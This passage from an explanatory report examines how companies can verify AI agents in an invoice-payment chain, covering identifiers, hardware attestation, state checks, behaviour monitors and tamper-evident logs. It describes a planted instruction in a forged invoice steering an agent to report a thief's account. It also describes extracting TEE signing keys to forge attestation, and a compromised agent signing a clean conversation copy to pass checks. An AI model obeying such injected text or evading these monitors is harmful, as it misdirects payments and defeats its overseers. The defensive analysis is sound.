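Supporters of decentralized identity reply that a DID document contains no personal details and that the holder decides which credentials to show to whom. For instance, an agent could use a credential that covers only age to prove that its user is an adult without showing the user's address. That limits what a service learns from the credential, but it doesn't prevent tracking by the DID. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues designed their identities to be long-lived, and if an agent presented the same DID everywhere, anyone could link its interactions.

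An agent could use a different identifier with every service. This would make its activities much harder to link, but the agent could not carry its reputation from one service to another, and large groups of fake agents would be harder to detect. An issuer could reduce this tradeoff by giving each person exactly one pseudonym per service, which would prevent duplicates within a service and tracking between services. The issuer would need a reliable way to recognize the same person twice, and people would have to trust it not to reveal which pseudonyms belong to the same person.

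The task determines how much identification is justified. Flanagan notes that a service may not need to identify an agent, and that proving an agent has authority for an action doesn't always require naming the person who gave it. A weather service could answer anonymous agents, but a company paying for steel has a good reason to know exactly which firm sent the invoice, and that firm has little reason to hide its identity.

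### A familiar sender can still be wrong

The real supplier's agent can make a mistake, obey a planted instruction or come under an intruder's control, and still pass the challenge. *Intent, Not Identity* (Reyzelman, 2026) argues in its subtitle that the web's new identity layer will show who is knocking at the door, but not whether to open it.

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues consider a compromised provider more serious than a newly created fraudulent one, because the attacker inherits any trust that other organizations have placed in it. If the company had put the supplier's domain on an approved list, a malicious card on that domain would benefit from the approval. How much signatures help depends on where the supplier keeps its signing key. If the key is on the web server, the intruder can sign the replacement card. If it is on a separate machine that the intruder hasn't reached, the replacement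 card will fail the signature check.

Proof of identity can even encourage misplaced confidence, although the TrustFork experiments showed only that confirming a subagent's model did not reduce harm. The reader's software should pass on exactly what it has established. For example, it should say "the supplier's key signed this invoice" rather than "verified invoice", which could lead the checker to skip comparing the invoice with the account on file.

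Identification is most useful for limiting who can approach the company and for finding out afterward who did what. A fraudster without the supplier's key can't send an invoice in the supplier's name. If the supplier's real billing agent sends a false invoice, the signature is strong evidence of its source, and the company can block that key and call the supplier. The signature doesn't settle who should bear the loss. Flanagan thinks helping to answer that question is perhaps the best reason to identify agents, but Otsuka and colleagues found in April 2026 that no jurisdiction had established a liability framework for autonomous agents.

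## Can an agent prove what software it is running and what it has done?

A digital signature shows that the supplier's billing agent can use a certain key, but not which program is using it. The supplier, or an intruder, may have replaced the billing software since the company last dealt with the agent. Remote attestation gives the company evidence of what software is running on a machine it cannot inspect. The company can later use signed logs to establish what each agent did before the money went missing.

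### Measuring a program from outside

Attestation usually relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor that isolates a program so that even the machine's operating system cannot read or change it. Isolation alone doesn't show an outsider which program is inside, as *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains, so the hardware also measures the program. If the supplier runs its billing agent in a TEE, the company can check the agent in four steps.

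1. When the billing program loads, the processor computes a hash of it, called the measurement (*m*). Changing a single character of the program would change *m*.
2. The company's software sends a new random challenge (*c*).
3. The processor signs the measurement and the challenge with a protected key that the supplier cannot read. A certificate from the chip maker or cloud provider covers the matching public key.
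4. The company's software checks the signature and the challenge, then compares the measurement with an approved value.

σ = Sign(hardware key, *m* ‖ *c*)

Accept only if σ is valid, *c* is the challenge just sent, and *m* = *m*<sub>approved</sub>

Without the challenge, the supplier could replace the program and keep presenting an old report. The signed report should also include the key for the current encrypted connection, or an impostor could forward a genuine report from another machine.

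The approved hash has to come from somebody who has examined the program, because attestation proves "code identity, not benignity" (*The Proxy Knows Too Much*). A hash doesn't show what the program does, so the company needs an audit of the source code and a build process that always produces the same hash from that code. Without these, the company may learn that the supplier is running the same program as last week but not whether that program is safe.

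### What the measurement leaves out

An ordinary program's code largely determines what it will do. An agent's behavior also depends on text that arrives after the program has loaded.

| Part of the reader agent | Does a measurement at startup cover it? |
|---|---|
| Program code | Yes |
| Model weights | Only if the model runs inside the measured system |
| Standing instructions | Only if they are fixed and the developer includes them |
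| Conversation so far | No |
| Invoices and other retrieved text | No |
| Memory that changes between jobs | No |

Suppose the reader agent passes attestation at 9:00 and at 9:05 opens a forged invoice containing a planted instruction. The reader follows the instruction and reports the thief's account number. If the checker asks for a new attestation at 9:06, it gets the same measurement as before, because the instruction changed what the reader reported without changing the approved software it runs.

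The company could extend the measurement to include a hash of each invoice. That would prove which invoice the reader had opened, which would be useful in a dispute. The hash would cover the whole invoice, including the planted instruction, but would not show whether the reader had obeyed that instruction.

*When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of protected hardware for agents, describes other gaps. If someone tampered with the model's weights before the hardware measured them, the model will attest correctly and still behave as the attacker intended. An operator may also be able to restore an agent to an older snapshot. The agent would then have the right code but might have lost last week's note that a supplier's account was fraudulent. In a chain of agents, attestation at every handoff can establish which code each agent runs, but not whether the finance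 director's original intention was passed on accurately.

Some designs list a model's hash in the agent's identity document, but this proves very little. Ramil and colleagues point out that the document is only a description. An owner could leave the hash unchanged and run a different model. They add that workload identity systems such as SPIFFE confirm which container is running, but not which model weights are loaded.

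### Two systems and what they cost

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents Omega, a system that runs many agents inside one protected virtual machine and connects that machine to an Nvidia H100 graphics processor with its own protected memory. Omega's reports cover the supporting software, the agent's code, the model, any add-on weights, the user's input and the result. Most of these stay the same between requests, so Omega measures them once and reuses the values.

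The first attestation is slow, taking 8.3 seconds for the platform, 15.6 for the model and 1.6 for the agent. Measuring the input and output of each later request added about 0.2 seconds. On a benchmark of web tasks, Omega was on average 7% slower than agents in ordinary virtual machines and 36% slower than agents in containers, a lighter form of isolation. Both percentages exclude the time spent on measurement and come from a prototype without the internal barriers meant to separate the agents from one another and from Omega's own software. Bodea and colleagues estimate that the barriers would add at most 0.03%.

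Omega also checks each tool call against a policy, and these checks, rather than attestation, stopped the attacks in its tests. Across five kinds of attack, about 98% of attempts succeeded without the policies and none succeeded with them. This is a best-case result because the researchers wrote a policy for each attack. When an attack instructed the agent to inflate a money transfer, for example, the policy asked the user to confirm the payment.

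*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a narrower system that lets a developer prove that a public safety filter ran before an agent replied, while keeping the agent itself secret. The trusted execution environment measures the filter and the program around it, then signs that measurement together with a hash of the user's request and the reply. The developer's agent loads afterward and is not measured. When the researchers altered the filter, the signed report or the reply, verification failed every time.

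Filtering and replying took 25% to 38% longer with the TEE, and creating each signed report took another tenth of a second. The rented machine cost about 18 times as much per hour, mainly because the protected program needed more memory. Neither the delay nor the price seems prohibitive for a chain that pays a few hundred invoices a day.

A user could receive a valid proof along with a harmful answer, because the filter can miss unsafe content. In tests by Jin and colleagues, one filter caught just 54% of it. A dishonest developer can also study the public filter and look for ways around it. The researchers therefore warn against advertising their system as proof of safety.

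Forough and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of more than 600 IT leaders in which 18% of organizations used this kind of hardware in production and 57% were testing it, though not only for agents. They also cite tests in which protecting the graphics processor reduced a model's throughput by 4% to 8%. They found no established system that combines the available parts to protect a whole chain of agents.

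### When the hardware itself fails

Everything so far assumes that nobody can extract the processor's signing key. In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech disclosed *TEE.fail*, an attack on the protections in recent server processors. According to SecurityWeek, an attacker with physical access to a machine can recover secret keys from Intel's and AMD's environments. The attacker can then undermine Nvidia's attestation and run AI workloads without any protection. The forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that the researchers forged an Intel report that contained meaningless measurements but passed verification at the highest trust level.

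According to the same post, Intel and AMD don't promise that their products will stop physical attacks of this kind, and AMD plans no firmware update. Omega isn't designed to stop physical attacks either, or attacks that infer secrets from timing and other side effects.

Attestation therefore depends on who can get to the machine. If the company rents protected hardware from a large cloud provider, a thief would have to get into a guarded data center. If the supplier keeps the billing agent on a server in its own office, the supplier both provides the proof and is best placed to forge it. This makes attestation weakest between strangers, who have the most use for it. The company can limit the damage by keeping a separate policy check in front of the payer. In tests by Safin and colleagues, such a check stopped every unsafe action after the attacker had obtained the signing key.

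### Asking about the agent's present state

*AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tries to cover what changes while an agent runs by adding tests of its current condition to the decentralized identifiers and credentials that agents can use to identify themselves. It does not need a TEE. The company's reader would check the supplier's billing agent as follows.

1. The reader sends a random challenge. The billing agent signs it together with its credentials, and the reader looks up the keys on a public blockchain to verify both.
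2. The reader sets a small task that requires certain tools, such as summarizing a new piece of text, looking up the date and computing a hash. It checks the answer and how long the answer took.
3. If the two agents have already been talking, each computes a hash of the conversation. The billing agent signs its hash, and the reader compares it with its own.

The full exchange took about 13.5 seconds, whether one pair of agents or 50 pairs ran it at once. Identification took about 6.5 seconds, mostly spent waiting for the blockchain. The small task took about as long, and comparing conversations took less than a second. Total throughput rose from 0.07 to 3.25 exchanges per second as the researchers added pairs. Every pair had its own verifier, so the experiment doesn't show that one company could check 50 suppliers at once. A 13.5-second delay is acceptable before a large payment but too long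 for a subagent that exists for only 20 seconds.

The task shows that the billing agent is online, can follow instructions and can use the named tools, but an agent influenced by a planted instruction could do all of that too. The matching hashes show that neither side has lost or altered their shared conversation. They would still match if the planted text were in that conversation, because both sides would have it, or if the billing agent had read it somewhere else, because the shared conversation would not contain it.

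Xu and colleagues offer a proof that an attacker has almost no chance of getting a false state accepted. For the conversation check, the proof treats a false hash as a forged signature. But a compromised agent has its own signing key, so it doesn't need to forge a signature. It could keep a clean copy of the conversation, sign the hash of that copy and give its model something else to read. The check is better suited to catching faults, such as an agent that restarted and forgot the job, than dishonest agents.

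Another approach is to monitor what the agent does. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, a system for shared supercomputers that is designed to catch hijacked agents that still have valid credentials. AEGIS gives each job a profile of the files, network addresses, tools and amounts of data it should need. A monitor on each machine records the agent's requests to the operating system and sends signed evidence to a central verifier. If the agent goes outside the job's profile, AEGIS can slow, suspend or end the job, or withdraw the agent's access.

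With evidence sent every second, AEGIS detected all four kinds of attack the researchers built, with a median delay of less than a second. It raised no false alarms on the ordinary jobs they tested. The profiles alone caught 75% of attacks. Adding patterns from known attacks raised this to 100%, but a new attack might not match those patterns.

After a delay of one second, there may still be time to interrupt an agent that is copying a large database, but a payment could already have gone through. A payment to a thief might also fit the payer's profile.

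### Linking each record to the one before

If the payment does go through, the company needs a reliable account of what happened. An ordinary log file is poor evidence, because anyone who controls the machine can edit it. A hash chain makes edits detectable by including the hash of each entry in the next one. Suppose the log records the reader's report, the checker's approval and the payment:

*h*<sub>1</sub> = H(report)

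*h*<sub>2</sub> = H(approval ‖ *h*<sub>1</sub>)

*h*<sub>3</sub> = H(payment ‖ *h*<sub>2</sub>)

If someone later changes the account number in the report, *h*<sub>1</sub>, *h*<sub>2</sub> and *h*<sub>3</sub> all change. An intruder who controls the whole log could recalculate all three, so somebody outside the company should hold a copy of the latest hash. Signing each entry also helps, as long as the intruder doesn't have the signing key.

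Deleting the last entry, the payment, is easier to hide because the first two entries still form a valid chain. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) tested a log of this kind and found that the log exposed changed entries and forged signatures but not deletions from the end, because nothing recorded how long the log should be.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a system that regularly publishes a 32-byte summary of an agent's log on a public blockchain. Each summary includes the one before it, so a missing batch leaves a visible gap. In tests on synthetic records, the full system detected every edit, deletion, reordering and attempt to show different histories to different people, with no false alarms. Recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, and publishing summaries for 100,000 events cost $2.30. Entries written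 since the last summary remain exposed to tampering, and publishing more often shortens that period but costs more.

Checking a very long log need not be slow. *Right to History* (2026) cites work by Crosby and Wallach in which a log of 80 million events needed only 3 kilobytes of proof. Public logs of website certificates already use the same kind of structure.

### Following a message back to its source

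A chained log can also restore some of the provenance lost at a handoff. Each entry in the Agent Flight Recorder has fields for the proposed action, the rules checked, any human approval, the action taken, its effects, and hashes of the sources the agent had read. If another agent requested the work, the entry names that agent and includes the hash of the matching entry in that agent's log. An investigator could start with the payment and follow these links to the approval, the reader's report and the invoice.

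Separate fields make the search much more precise. When Bindschaedler and colleagues searched for delegated tasks, every result from the structured records was relevant, compared with about one in 13 from a plain text search. The record still can't show which source influenced the agent. If the reader had opened 30 documents before writing its report, the entry would list all 30. The recorder leaves out the model's reasoning, partly for privacy and partly because reasoning varies so much between models.

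These links help only if every agent writes its entries. The Agent Flight Recorder protects the entries it receives but does not try to guarantee that it receives all of them. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) distinguishes integrity (recorded entries are protected) from completeness (no entries are missing), and argues that completeness requires a second record that the agent does not write.

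Zhao illustrates this with invented records from a firm that claims a person approves every external email. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its own chat window, and the mail server confirms delivery. But the server that issues permissions has no record of a matching approval. If that server's log is complete, the claim is false, even if the agent's log is properly signed. For another email, the permission server has lost its records for that hour, so nobody can tell whether a person approved it.

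In the invoice chain, the bank statement can serve as the second record because every payment passes through the bank. If a payment appears on the statement but not in the agents' log, the log is incomplete. A logged payment that is missing from the statement either failed or never happened.

### An accurate record of a false statement

Even a complete log with valid signatures can contain a false account number. The log proves that the reader reported that number, but it doesn't prove that the number belongs to the supplier. Copying the report into a permanent public record would not make it more accurate.

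An intruder can also write entries that are false from the start, and the hash chain would preserve them just as it preserves true ones. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that once an attacker controls the agent's machine, their system can protect older entries but cannot guarantee that new ones are true.

Human approvals have a similar limit. A signed approval can show that somebody using the finance director's account accepted a particular payment at a particular time but, as Zhao notes, not what that person understood. The log entry would be the same whether the director compared the account number with the supplier's contract or clicked "approve" without reading the request.
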